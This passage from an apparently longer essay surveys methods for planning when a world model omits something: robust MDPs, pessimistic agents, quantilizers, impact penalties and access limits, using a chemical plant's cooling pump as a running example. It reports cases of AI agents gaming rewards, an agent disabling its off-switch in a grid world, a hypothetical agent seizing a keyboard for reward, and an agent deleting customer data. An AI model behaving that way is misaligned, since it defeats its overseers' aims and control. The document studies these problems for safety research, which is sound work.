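| 1/(t + 1) | 9 | 99 | Polynomial time |
| About 1/[t(1 + ln t)] | About 8,100 | About 10⁴³ | Exponential time |
| 1/(t + 1)² | Never | Never | Impossible |

Halpern and colleagues use the last row as an example. The planner has a 1 in 4 chance of success on the first attempt, 1 in 9 on the second and 1 in 16 on the third. The chance that it has found nothing after t attempts is (t + 2)/(2t + 2), which never falls below one half. So even a planner that knows there is exactly one action left to find, and what that action is worth, may search forever without finding it.

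When success is possible, the URMAX algorithm achieves it by exploring a fixed number of times in each state. It uses the smallest number of attempts whose discovery probabilities add up to at least ln(4N/δ), where N is the number of states and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With ten states, a 5% chance of failure and a 1% chance of discovery per attempt, it explores 669 times in each state. URMAX doesn't need to be given the number of states or actions, because it starts with low guesses and keeps raising them.

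The theory applies to a planner that knows it may be unaware of something. A planner that does not know this has no reason to explore, and Halpern and colleagues set that case aside. The planner also has to know D, which is hard to estimate for a search nobody has carried out before.

Halpern and colleagues also model unknown actions, whereas the damage in the earlier cases mostly came from unknown effects of known actions. They consider unknown states a smaller difficulty, since a planner that reaches a new state by a known action can add it to the model and keep learning. That is reasonable in a video game. But the algorithm they build on, R-MAX, initially treats every untested action as if it gave the largest possible reward, so that the planner will try it. At the chemical plant, such a planner would be especially likely to switch off the pump.

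### Checking whether the data cover the plan

A more cautious planner would first check whether its data contain enough evidence about the action it wants to take. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called CURE that does this for world models that generate video. Such a model takes a picture of a scene and a proposed action, such as a push by a robot arm, and generates a video of the result, which can look entirely realistic even when it is wrong. The planner picks the action whose video ends closest to the goal.

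CURE starts from a limit on regret, which is how much worse the planner's choices are on average than the best available ones:

regret ≤ ε × ‖α\* − α‖ + (predicted value of the best actions − predicted value of the planner's choices)

ε is the model's typical error on its training data, after subtracting error common to all the actions. The weight α compares how often the planner chooses an action with how often that action occurs in the data, and α\* is the same weight for the best possible planner. The vertical bars denote the size of the difference between α and α\*, which is large when the two planners disagree about actions that are rare in the data.

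Since nobody knows the best possible planner, CURE compares the planner with each fixed action b instead:

certificate for b = predicted advantage over b − ε × ‖α_b − α‖

The model passes if no certificate falls below a small negative tolerance. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the planner prefers a push that it predicts will be better than b by 0.3. If each push makes up 25% of the data, the second term is 0.14 and the certificate is positive. If the preferred push makes up only 0.5% of the data, the second term is 0.71 and the certificate is negative, even though the predicted advantage is still 0.3.

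Kim and colleagues tested CURE on simulated physics, a simulated robot arm, and a task in which a robot pushes blocks around a table. They scaled regret so that the best available action scores 0 and a random one scores 1. In the simulated table task, 22% of decisions passed, with an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. When they instead selected the 22% of decisions whose videos had the best image quality by a standard measure, average regret was higher for those decisions than for the rest, at 0.49 compared with 0.26.

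If the certificate fails, CURE can give more weight to rare examples in training or collect new ones. Kim and colleagues compared several ways of choosing 300 new clips for the table task, starting from data in which 99.5% of clips showed only the robot's default action.

| How they chose the new clips | Regret after retraining |
|---|---|
| No new clips | 0.73 |
| Actions missing from the data (CURE) | 0.29 |
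| All actions equally | 0.31 |
| The action the model ranked best | 0.34 |
| Where the model was most uncertain | 0.38 |
| More of the same kind of data | 0.38 |

Exploring where the model was uncertain worked no better than collecting more of the same kind of data. This fits the earlier finding that a model's uncertainty often fails to reflect its gaps, just as the members of an ensemble can agree because they share an omission. Counting what the data contained was a better guide to what to explore. CURE did only slightly better here than treating all actions equally. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a lack of data on nearly every action.

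Switching off the pump should fail this kind of certification, because the plant's records contain no day with the pump off. But the certificate counts past actions using the planner's own categories. If the planner classes the decision as "cut power to a circuit", and the plant has safely cut power to dozens of other circuits, the data appear to cover it. The bound also relies on a standard assumption of causal inference, that nothing missing from the records influenced both the choice of action and its result. And CURE calculates the value of an outcome from the video, so it misses damage outside the frame. A robot could pass despite knocking a cup off the far side of the table, out of view.

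### When finding the gap causes the harm

To fill a gap in the data, somebody has to take the missing action. Kim and colleagues could do this in simulation, where a bad push does no damage. They could not carry out the untried actions for the recordings of real robots, so a separate model had to score the results. A simulator also contains only what its designers included. If a simulation of the plant omits the pump, it cannot show that failures increase when the pump is switched off.

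Trying a plan on a small scale can limit the damage. If China's government had first killed the sparrows in only a few counties, insects might still have eaten the crops there, but the rest of the country would have kept its birds. A trial can also be too small or too short to show the problem. If the plant has a 20% chance of failing on each day without the pump, a one-day trial goes well four times out of five. The engineers would need to leave the pump off for 14 days to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. That is acceptable if a failure means a few hours of lost production, but if it means an explosion, the trial could cause the accident they want to avoid. Leaving the decision to a mentor helps only if the mentor already knows about the pump.

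The designers of Castle Bravo learned from the test itself how much energy lithium-7 could add to an explosion, but by then the fallout was on its way to the islands.

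## Does planning for the worst case protect against the unknown?

A planner that can't safely test a plan can still look for one that would turn out acceptably under many different models. It keeps a set of models that might be true, calculates how each policy would do under the least favourable of them, and picks the policy whose worst result is best. If J(π, M) is the value of policy π when model M is true, the planner looks for the π that achieves

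max over π of [ min over M in the set of J(π, M) ]

This is max-min planning. Suppose the planner at the chemical plant has three models of the circuit it wants to switch off. The table gives the monthly savings in thousands of dollars.

| Plan | The circuit powers only lights | It also powers a fan that protects a machine | It powers the cooling pump | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the power | 10 | 4 | −500 | −500 |
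| Leave it on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The planner leaves the power on. It would do so however unlikely the pump seemed, because the calculation doesn't use the models' probabilities. But without the third model, the worst result of cutting the power is a saving of 4, so the planner cuts it. Max-min planning protects the plant only if the set includes a model in which cutting the power is disastrous, and versions of the method differ mainly in how they choose the models.

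### A margin around each probability

Robust Markov decision processes date from 1973 and became an active field after papers by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui in 2005. The planner estimates transition probabilities from data, puts a margin around each estimate, and plans for the worst values within the margins. Grand-Clément (*Robust Markov Decision Processes*, 2026) notes that the margin can depend on how often the planner has observed each transition.

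For example, suppose a sprinkler controller has used one watering schedule on 400 days, and the grass was green on 90% of them. It has used another on 10 days, and the grass was green every time. An ordinary planner picks the second schedule. But the lower 95% confidence limit on the success rate is about 87% for the first schedule and 74% for the second, so a robust planner keeps the first.

The guarantee depends on whether the set of transition probabilities used for planning includes the true ones. According to Grand-Clément, the policy achieves at least its worst-case value with a probability no lower than the chance that the set includes them. If the set can't include them, that chance is zero and the guarantee offers no protection.

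For arbitrary sets, even evaluating the worst case of a single policy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem. Researchers therefore often use rectangular sets, in which the worst probabilities for each state can be chosen separately. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) credits the 2005 papers with showing that if the probabilities for each action can also be chosen separately, the best policy can be a rule with one fixed action per state.

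The simplification makes planners more cautious than they need to be. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) calls rectangular sets "quite conservative" because they ignore links between states. For example, a garden has the same soil on hot and cool days, but a rectangular set allows the soil to drain like sand on hot days and like clay on cool ones, if that is the worst combination.

A worst-case planner can still learn as it goes. In an example of Grand-Clément's, a planner repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, but the planner doesn't know which is which. Without memory, the best it can do is choose at random each time. If it can remember the result of its first random choice, it can take the rewarded action every time after that, which raises the guaranteed value from 2.4 to 4.3 at a discount factor of 0.9. But learning this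 way works only because a wrong first choice loses so little reward.

The margins apply to movements between states the planner has listed. They can cover some omissions by accident. If the well is dry, the soil stays dry after watering, and a wide enough margin allows for that result. But the basic method assumes that the unknown probabilities stay constant, and a well that empties over the summer changes them. No margin covers the neighbour's flooded cellar, because no listed state includes the flood.

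Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, also object that the 2005 papers assume the planner approximately knows every transition probability. To learn them all, the planner would have to visit the failure states it is supposed to avoid. It could instead give untried actions the widest possible margins, but then it would rarely try anything new.

### Penalties for leaving the data

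A learned model of a robot's surroundings has too many states for a table of margins. A simpler approach is to reduce the reward wherever the model is unsure:

adjusted reward = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty

MOPO, a 2020 method for learning from recorded data, works this way. MOReL, from the same year, ends the simulated plan with a large penalty when it reaches a region the data don't cover. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives code for MOPO's approach that measures uncertainty by the variance of an ensemble's predictions. Such penalties are closely related to margins, and *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) connects them to a "soft" form of the robust decision process.

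A penalty can help in the earlier comparison of 1,000 familiar plans with ten unfamiliar ones, where an unfamiliar plan nearly always looked best although all were worth 0. Suppose the uncertainty is the standard deviation of a plan's error, 0.5 for familiar plans and 3 for unfamiliar ones. Setting λ to 1 lowers the average apparent value of the best-looking familiar plan from 1.62 to 1.12 and that of the best-looking unfamiliar plan from 4.62 to 1.62, so the unfamiliar plan still looks better on average. Setting λ to 2 lowers these averages to 0.62 and −1.38, and a familiar plan then usually looks best. But if the models in the ensemble all omit the same thing, the estimated uncertainty may be 0.5 for both kinds of plan, in which case the penalty lowers every plan's value equally and doesn't change which one looks best.

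Recent work on robots builds this caution into safety filters, which check each proposed action and override it if it seems likely to lead to a failure. The filters work on latent states, the compressed descriptions that a world model makes from camera images and other sensor data. The filter in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) treats any predicted state as a failure if the model's uncertainty about it exceeds a threshold. *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares the model's predictions with what the robot then observes. It uses the errors to determine the size of an uncertainty set, and judges safety by the worst state in that set. This allows for unanticipated errors, but only after the robot has encountered some.

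*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) extends a proof of safe exploration to planners that must also learn the rewards and costs of their actions. The proof requires a calibrated model, one whose uncertainty estimates are large enough to cover its errors. A model that omits the pump could fail this requirement without any sign of it in the data.

Even an accurate measure of uncertainty may not indicate danger. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) found that a navigation model's uncertainty rose in open space, where there was nothing to hit, while signals based on a laser distance sensor rose near boundaries. The paper recommends checking any proposed warning signal against collision records.

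State aliasing also affects safety filters. If a safe and an unsafe situation share a latent state, the filter has to allow both or refuse both. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares three ways of adding safety information. The filter that used a separate encoder, trained only on examples labelled safe or unsafe, refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. But people can supply such labels only for dangers they recognise.

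### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter wanted an agent that would avoid failures its designers had not thought of. Their agent starts with a large class of world models, gives each a prior probability, and updates these probabilities by Bayes's rule. It also has a mentor, such as a human, who can choose actions on its behalf. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It takes its most probable models, starting from the top, until their total probability exceeds a fixed share β.
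2. It finds the policy whose worst value across those models is highest.
3. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world.
4. If the mentor's value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, it lets the mentor choose. It also does so if its own worst-case value is zero. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

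Suppose the agent gives the three models of the plant's circuit probabilities of 70%, 28% and 2%. With β = 0.95, the agent considers only the first two models, which total 98%. It leaves out the third, which contains the pump, so its own policy is to cut the power. With β = 0.99, it includes the third model and leaves the power on. A planner that averaged over all three models would also leave the power on, because cutting it leads to an average loss of 1.9. A 95% pessimistic agent can therefore be less cautious than one that averages, because it ignores models outside its set however bad the outcomes they predict.

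The random amount in the fourth step makes the agent ask more often when the mentor seems able to improve more on the agent's worst-case value. Values are scaled between 0 and 1. Suppose the random amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. If the mentor would get 0.8 and the agent's worst-case value is 0.5, the agent asks 15% of the time. If the difference shrinks to 0.02, it asks 1% of the time.

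Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of the agent asking the mentor falls towards zero. Roughly, this is because the agent keeps asking while the mentor seems able to do better, and it learns from each answer what the mentor's actions lead to. Its most probable models become accurate about those actions, so even its worst-case estimate of the value of copying the mentor approaches the true value. It then departs from the mentor's policy only when an alternative looks at least as good in the worst case.

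The agent can also outperform its mentor. In one example, heads earns 1 and tails earns ½, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. At any level of pessimism, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

These results describe the long run and give no bound on how long it takes to get there. The agent may also never stop asking questions, even if the probability that it asks falls towards zero. If this probability fell in proportion to 1/t, for instance, the agent would keep asking forever, but less and less often.

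### Why it respects precedent

The main safety result concerns events that have never happened. An event E can be anything that a program could recognise from the agent's history and its latest action, within some limit on time and memory. Let μ be the true world, and let μ_E be a model that matches it exactly until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. If w(μ_E) is the prior probability of that model, then

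chance that the agent never causes E for the first time ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / w(μ_E)

This holds over the agent's whole lifetime. Until E happens, μ and μ_E predict the same observations, so no evidence can favour one over the other. If β is high enough, μ_E probably stays in the agent's set. Any policy that would cause E at the next step then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore chooses another policy or, if every policy has a worst-case value of zero, lets the mentor decide.

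An agent that plans for the worst case can avoid a disaster that nobody has defined or knows is possible. At the chemical plant, the agent can keep the pump running without a model of the pump. Power to the pump's circuit has never been cut, and the agent will leave it on if one of its models predicts zero reward after a cut, even if that model is wrong about what would follow. This is an advantage over an agent that needs a list of possible failures.

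Cohen and Hutter also suggest informally that pessimism could help with a gap in the objective. Suppose an agent receives its reward when a human operator types a number. In one model, reward depends on the operator's satisfaction. In another, it depends only on which keys are pressed, so the best plan might be to seize the keyboard. If the agent considers both models, that plan has a low worst-case value because it would not satisfy the operator.

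### What the theorem requires

The theorem assumes realisability, which means that the true world is one of the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter consider this harmless if the class of models is broad enough, for example if it includes essentially every model a computer program can express. The theorem then covers events that would surprise everyone, as long as some model in the class can describe them. But any agent people can build will consider a much smaller class, which may not contain the true world.

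In that case the agent may be no more cautious than an ordinary planner, because its beliefs can narrow to a wrong model, as Berk showed. After 100 tosses in the earlier coin example, the agent's set would typically contain only one model, and it would be false, even with β = 0.999999.

The theorem may also require extreme pessimism. Suppose each extra bit needed to describe a model halves its prior probability, and adding E to the true model takes 20 bits. Then μ_E is about a million times less probable than μ. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long period under the mentor's control could raise the agent's confidence in the true model before the agent starts acting. But this would not change the ratio of μ's probability to μ_E's, because the two models predict the same observations. Even if the agent were almost certain of μ, a 99% guarantee would need a β of about 0.99999999.

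That weakens their argument that the agent would be useful. They expect a 99% pessimistic agent to outperform people because people often overlook patterns that are 99% likely to be real. An agent with a β of 0.99999999 could safely rely only on patterns that are much more certain, and these are presumably rarer.

In the forum post *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), michaelcohen, the paper's first author, concedes that it is unclear how useful the agent would be at a safe level of pessimism. It might never learn to do much better than a human. Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, takes this to mean that the agent may end up always deferring to its mentor. The theorem rules that out for any β below 1, but it sets no time limit, so the agent could still defer for longer than anyone is willing to wait.

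The post also notes that the theorem covers events an action causes immediately. To cover delayed harm, it must be applied to a different event, such as "the agent takes an action that will probably lead to E". A program may need more time or memory to recognise this event than to recognise E, and this may exceed the limits the designers chose.

The theorem also does not restrict what the mentor does. If the agent asks the plant's manager, and the manager doesn't know about the pump either, the manager may cut the power. Cohen and Hutter expect the mentor only to avoid disaster when choosing actions, not to recognise a dangerous plan. This requirement is weaker, but the designers of Castle Bravo would not have met it.

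Finally, the agent would need far too much computation to run. The post calls it "definitely not tractable" and says approximations might lose the safety guarantee. It suggests having an adversary search for a simple world model that fits past observations but makes the agent's plan look bad. That would be a useful test, but a failed search would not prove that no such model exists.

### How large should the set be?

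Every form of worst-case planning faces a dilemma over how wide a set of models to consider. A set that is too narrow misses the omitted system, as the plant's set did without the third model. If the set is too wide, every action is disastrous in some model. For example, if the plant's set included a fourth model in which leaving the circuit on starts a fire, with a result of −500, both plans would have the same worst result and the planner would have no reason to prefer either. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 finding by Gaskett that extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

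Data can break the tie, because a thousand days with the power on and no fire are strong evidence against the fourth model but no evidence against the third. A planner that starts with a wide set of models and removes those that fit the data badly will therefore tend to keep doing what has worked before.

That is sensible at the chemical plant, but it is dangerous if the usual practice is causing slow damage. Canada's cod quotas had years of precedent while the stock was shrinking. If the planner considers one model in which continued fishing destroys the stock and another in which stopping ruins the coastal towns, the planner may not be able to decide from the worst case alone.

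The margins, the penalty λ and the share β all set how cautious the planner is. Past data can help to choose their values for errors like those the planner has already made, but not how much caution is needed to allow for a system that has left no trace in the data.

### Penalising distance from the stated models

Some economists start from the assumption that every model on the list may be wrong. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, distinguish structured models, which have some scientific or other substantive motivation, from unstructured ones, which serve only to show how the structured models might be wrong. The further an unstructured model is from the nearest structured one, the less it counts. In the most convenient version, the value of a plan is

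min over all models p of [ expected utility under p + λ × distance from p to the nearest structured model ]

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appears in Berk's result. A small λ means more caution, because it reduces the penalty on distant models. As λ grows without limit, the formula becomes ordinary max-min planning over the structured models. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues therefore describe an ordinary max-min planner as neutral towards misspecification, meaning that it guards against not knowing which of its models is right but not against all of them being wrong.

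With a single structured model, the value is −λ × ln(average of e^(−utility/λ)). Suppose a plan loses 100 if there is an accident and gains 10 otherwise.

| λ | Value if the model gives the accident a chance of 1 in 1,000 | Value if the model gives it no chance |
|---|---|---|
| No limit (no fear of misspecification) | 9.9 | 10 |
| 100 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 20 | 5.6 | 10 |
| 10 | −31 | 10 |

In the middle column, more caution eventually turns an attractive plan into one to avoid, although the stated chance of an accident never changes. This protects against a probability that is too low. The last column stays at 10 because no amount of caution can raise a probability of zero. This restriction follows from the criterion's axioms, one of which requires the decision-maker to be indifferent between two plans if they are certain to have the same results under every structured model.

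The criterion also fails when the model includes the accident but omits its connection to the plan. Suppose the plant's model assigns a failure the same small chance whether the power is on or off. Caution gives the failure more weight, but equally for both plans. Cutting the power therefore still scores better by the amount it saves, whatever the value of λ.

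## Does limiting what a plan can change protect against the unknown?

A worst-case planner still cut the power at the chemical plant when no model on its list connected the power supply to the failures. Another approach is to restrict the plan itself, which in principle doesn't require anyone to know what the model leaves out. Engineers can keep the planner close to what people ordinarily do, penalize it for the changes it causes, or limit what it has access to.

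### Choosing at random from the best ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a planner called a quantilizer. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a human would be likely to take. It ranks the actions by predicted value and picks one at random from the top fraction q, instead of taking the best one. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarises Taylor's work, the expected harm from a quantilizer with q = 0.1 is at most 10 times that from the trusted distribution.

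Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the reason. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Discarding the worst 90% of the distribution and rescaling the rest makes each remaining action at most 10 times more likely. In general, Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. If c(a) is a cost that the planner's prediction leaves out, and c(a) is never negative, then

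expected hidden cost = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a)

The last sum is the expected hidden cost of an action drawn from the trusted distribution. If that is 0.01 and q is 0.1, the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 0.01/0.1 = 0.1.

Suppose operators at the chemical plant have found many changes that save electricity, and one in every 1,000 disables a protection that nobody has listed, causing a $500,000 loss. That change also saves the most electricity, so the planner's model ranks it first.

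| How the planner chooses | Chance of the dangerous change | Average hidden loss |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the operators (q = 1) | 0.1% | $500 |
| Picks from the best 10% | 1% | $5,000 |
| Picks from the best 1% | 10% | $50,000 |
| Takes the best-ranked change | 100% | $500,000 |

Unlike max-min planning, a quantilizer doesn't need a model in which the change is dangerous. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe even if you don't trust any particular apple.

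Taylor designed quantilizers for objectives that leave out something people care about, but the calculation applies to any hidden cost, including one that the world model fails to predict. Carey mentions that other researchers independently developed a similar method in 2017 for planning with learned world models.

Carey tested quantilizers on three games in which the stated reward differed from the real aim. In one, a car had to reach a finishing line but earned reward for being far to the right, and an agent trained to maximise the reward stayed on the right-hand hill. In another, a simulated hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, so it fell over. In the third, a pinball agent scored points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey assumed the designer did not want. Quantilizers did better at the real aim than the maximising agents in all three games. The quantilizer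 with q = 0.01 also clearly beat imitation of the human players at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball.

### Where the guarantee runs out

A bound of 10 times the ordinary harm is of little use if the ordinary harm is already unacceptable. If one ordinary action in 1,000 would cause a catastrophe, the quantilizer may cause one once every 100 decisions. If a harm is common in the trusted distribution, the quantilizer can make it certain. In the earlier water example, if past planners had chosen every split equally often, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would always use at least 90 units for irrigation and lose the fishery.

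The bound also grows quickly when harm depends on a combination of choices. Suppose a disaster happens only if three separate protections are all off, and people switch off each one independently in 1% of decisions. All three are then off one time in a million. If switching off a protection always ranks among the best tenth of actions, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 switches off each one 10% of the time, and all three are off one time in 1,000. Each decision multiplies the risk by 10. Over n such decisions, the bound grows by a factor of (1/q)ⁿ and soon exceeds any possible loss. A planner can avoid this by ranking complete plans and choosing once among the best tenth, but it gains less from one selection than from many. MIRI also notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

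Taylor's bound also depends on the assumption that hidden effects are never benefits. Suppose the top tenth of actions turn out 0.55 worse than predicted, and the rest turn out 0.05 better. Actions drawn from the trusted distribution are on average only 0.01 worse than predicted, because the small gains nearly cancel the large losses, but a quantilizer with q = 0.1 always chooses from the top tenth and loses 0.55. Carey extends the bound to cases where the possible benefit has a known limit. If neither benefits nor harms have a limit, only imitation keeps a guarantee.

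Finding a trustworthy distribution is also difficult. Records of human decisions can mislead if the people had information the planner lacks. For example, suppose doctors send home one in ten pneumonia patients with asthma, choosing those who look well. A planner without access to what the doctors saw would send home the same share but choose the patients at random, and some of them would be gravely ill. The bound would then apply to the planner's distribution, which is more dangerous than the doctors' own decisions.

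A language model trained on human writing could supply the distribution. The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers asking such a model for many proposals and keeping the best. An action can be chosen only if it is among the n proposals, so its probability rises by at most a factor of n, much as in a quantilizer with q = 1/n. The post concludes that this adds little, because more proposals give the planner more power but also weaken the guarantee. The model may also imitate somebody untrustworthy. One commenter replies that the method should be compared with planners that don't imitate people at all, and that an unsafe training distribution is a bigger worry than choosing the best proposal.

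Optimising less also makes a planner less useful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that restricting every decision will significantly reduce performance, and that the added safety probably won't justify the loss. It suggests a different limit, which is to train an agent only on outcomes within a short horizon and use a supervisor's approval in place of later outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues found in 2025 that such training can stop language-model agents from using multi-step plans to exploit their reward. However, whether it protects a system missing from the agent's world model depends on the supervisor knowing about that system.

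### Penalising side effects

Impact penalties allow unusual actions but charge for the changes they cause:

total reward = task reward − β × deviation from a baseline

The designer has to choose a baseline, a way to measure deviation from it, and the value of β. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shows that poor choices create new problems. If the baseline is the starting state, a robot in a sushi restaurant has a reason to take a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer eats it, because eating it is irreversible. If the baseline is what would have happened had the robot never acted, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back to be smashed. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both problems.

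One proposed measure of the deviation is relative reachability, the average loss in the planner's ability to reach each possible state. Suppose a room has ten vases and nothing else of interest. Breaking one puts half of all the arrangements of whole and broken vases permanently out of reach, so the deviation is 0.5. Breaking all ten gives 0.999. A simpler measure, based only on whether the planner can get back to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty in both cases, so after breaking one vase the planner has no reason to spare the others.

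Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure the planner's ability to pursue other goals instead. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the planner could expect for auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ mean doing nothing. The planner then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × [Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|] / [Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)]

Suppose a robot has two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if it does nothing. A shortcut through a vase leaves one at 10 and lowers the other to 4. The fraction is 6/20, or 0.3, and with λ = 0.67 the penalty is 0.2. The robot takes the shortcut only if it gains more than that.

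The formula penalises increases as well as decreases in a robot's prospects for achieving goals. If it penalised only decreases, a robot about to be switched off could prevent this without penalty, since staying on improves its prospects for almost every goal.

Turner and colleagues tested the method on five small grid worlds, where an agent might, for instance, push a crate irretrievably into a corner. The auxiliary goals were random and unrelated to side effects, but as few as five of them were enough to make the agent avoid side effects. Turner and colleagues' explanation is that goals overlap, so damage that interferes with one usually interferes with many others, probably including whatever people actually want. The penalty was meant to keep what people want attainable until the designers could notice a mistake and correct the reward.

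In one of the grid worlds, the agent would be switched off after two steps unless it disabled the switch. The version that learned without a model disabled it. The agent could still disable the switch after waiting one step, so waiting and disabling it immediately looked almost equally good for an auxiliary goal of staying on. With the discount factor in the experiments, the penalty for disabling the switch was 1 when it should have been 250. Comparing the consequences over several steps fixes this, but requires a model that predicts them.

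*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) reports a larger test in worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. A single random auxiliary goal was enough to avoid many side effects, with a modest loss of efficiency.

λ is hard to choose because a low value permits damage and a high one prevents the planner from doing its job. In the grid worlds, an agent with λ above 1 never reached its target. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ during operation and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This guarantee suits frequent, minor harm, but it is less useful against a disaster that need happen only once or harm that nobody records as undesirable.

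### Can a penalty protect something the model lacks?

A planner calculates these penalties from its own model. Relative reachability averages over the model's states, and the auxiliary goals assign rewards to the same states. If the model of the chemical plant has no variable for the cooling pump, its states don't specify whether the pump is running, so stopping the pump cannot make any state harder to reach or any goal harder to achieve. In the model, cutting the power only turns off a circuit that somebody can turn on again. The penalty is therefore close to zero, and raising λ or β makes little difference.

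The penalty fails in the same way when the model includes every variable but omits one of an action's effects. Dennett's robot R1 would have received no penalty for bringing the bomb along, because its model did not predict that the bomb would move.

Researchers have mostly tested these methods without such gaps. The planning agents in the 2019 grid-world experiments had perfect models, and Saisubramanian and colleagues classify relative reachability as a method for side effects that the agent can observe. The results therefore show that a planner can avoid damage nobody told it to avoid if it can predict that damage.

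The reply is that omitted systems often depend on things the model does include. China's plan to kill sparrows left out the insects that sparrows eat, but it included the sparrows. A planner that wanted more grain but was penalized for making states unreachable would have faced a large penalty for wiping out the sparrows. A penalty large enough to save them would also have kept the insects in check and protected the crops, even though the model didn't include insects.

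Limiting what a plan can change helps only if the harmful plan also makes a large or lasting change to something in the model. A penalty on such changes would apply to killing the sparrows but not to cutting the pump's power. The penalty also has to outweigh the reward. Krakovna and colleagues want an agent to break eggs when it makes an omelette, because the task is worth more than the penalty. If the government had made eliminating sparrows the goal itself, a planner might have killed them despite the penalty.

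A planner could also learn the auxiliary values from experience instead of calculating them from a model. If the plant kept failing with the pump off, those values would fall, and the penalty would rise even if the planner had no variable for the pump. But the planner could learn this only if somebody switched the pump off. The model-free agents in the grid worlds acted at random for 4,000 practice episodes, which was harmless because the crates were simulated. Random actions with a real pump could do damage.

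Penalties on single actions can also miss harm that builds up. *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) describes a self-driving car that people would forgive for splashing through a puddle occasionally, but not for doing so throughout the journey. The car's state includes everything it needs for navigation, but not how many puddles it has splashed through. The method learns a small separate program, called a finite state controller, that tracks the relevant history and predicts how bad the whole journey's side effects will be. The car then plans within limits on the predicted side effects and on how much of its normal performance it may give up. This adds the missing information without rebuilding the main model, but it needs example journeys that someone has already labelled by the severity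 of their side effects.

### Leaving others able to reach their goals

A planner can preserve all its own options and still take away someone else's. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) describes planning methods that consider what other agents can still do. In its example, a robot truck leaks oil as it drives to a factory. If the truck takes the direct route and does nothing about the oil, the trail blocks the path of a beaver and a raccoon. The truck can reach the factory either way, but if it cleans up a few squares of oil, the animals can still get through.

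The planner receives a list of agents and goals they might have, and looks for the plan that makes the fewest of those goals unreachable. One variant assumes that the other agents follow fixed policies, so a goal counts as lost if an agent's usual behaviour no longer achieves it, even if different behaviour would. Another variant changes as few facts as possible, which requires no list of goals but treats harmless and harmful changes alike.

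This approach also depends on the model. The researchers wrote the oil, its effects and the other agents' goals into the example by hand. If the oil were missing from the model, the direct route would appear to block nobody.

Klassen and colleagues argue that planning models learned from data could make side effects more likely. When people build a model by hand, they usually write the goal at the same time and know what every variable means. Someone who gives a goal to a learned model may not know which variables it has, or may misunderstand them, such as how small an object must be to count as "small". The model may also wrongly represent a side effect as impossible, so that nobody thinks to forbid it. If such planners become widely used, more of their users will be untrained people who expect a machine to infer unstated wishes as another person would.

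Learned models could also reduce the risk, since one built for general use may have a far larger vocabulary than an engineer would bother to write. It might represent vases even if the task is only to cross the room, which would let an impact penalty cover them. This benefit is lost if training keeps only what helps with a particular task, as MuZero's does. Klassen and colleagues therefore call for models that learn more of an action's effects than the current objective requires. Their position paper does not test whether learned models raise or lower the risk overall.

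A method from 2012 can help with effects the model cannot represent at all. The planner produces several plans, and a person chooses among them. A plant manager who knows about the pump could reject the plan that cuts its power without explaining the pump to the planner. The method requires human effort for each decision, and it doesn't help if every plan has the same flaw.

### Limits outside the planner

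Engineers can also restrict what a planner can do, whatever its model predicts. If an agent's access token works only for test data, the agent can't delete customers' data by mistake, as the agent at PocketOS did. Narrow permissions take time to set up, and they interrupt legitimate work when an agent needs something its token doesn't cover. They also reflect the engineers' own model of what is dangerous. If test and production systems share a disk and nobody has recorded this, an agent with access only to the test system may still fill the disk and bring down both systems.

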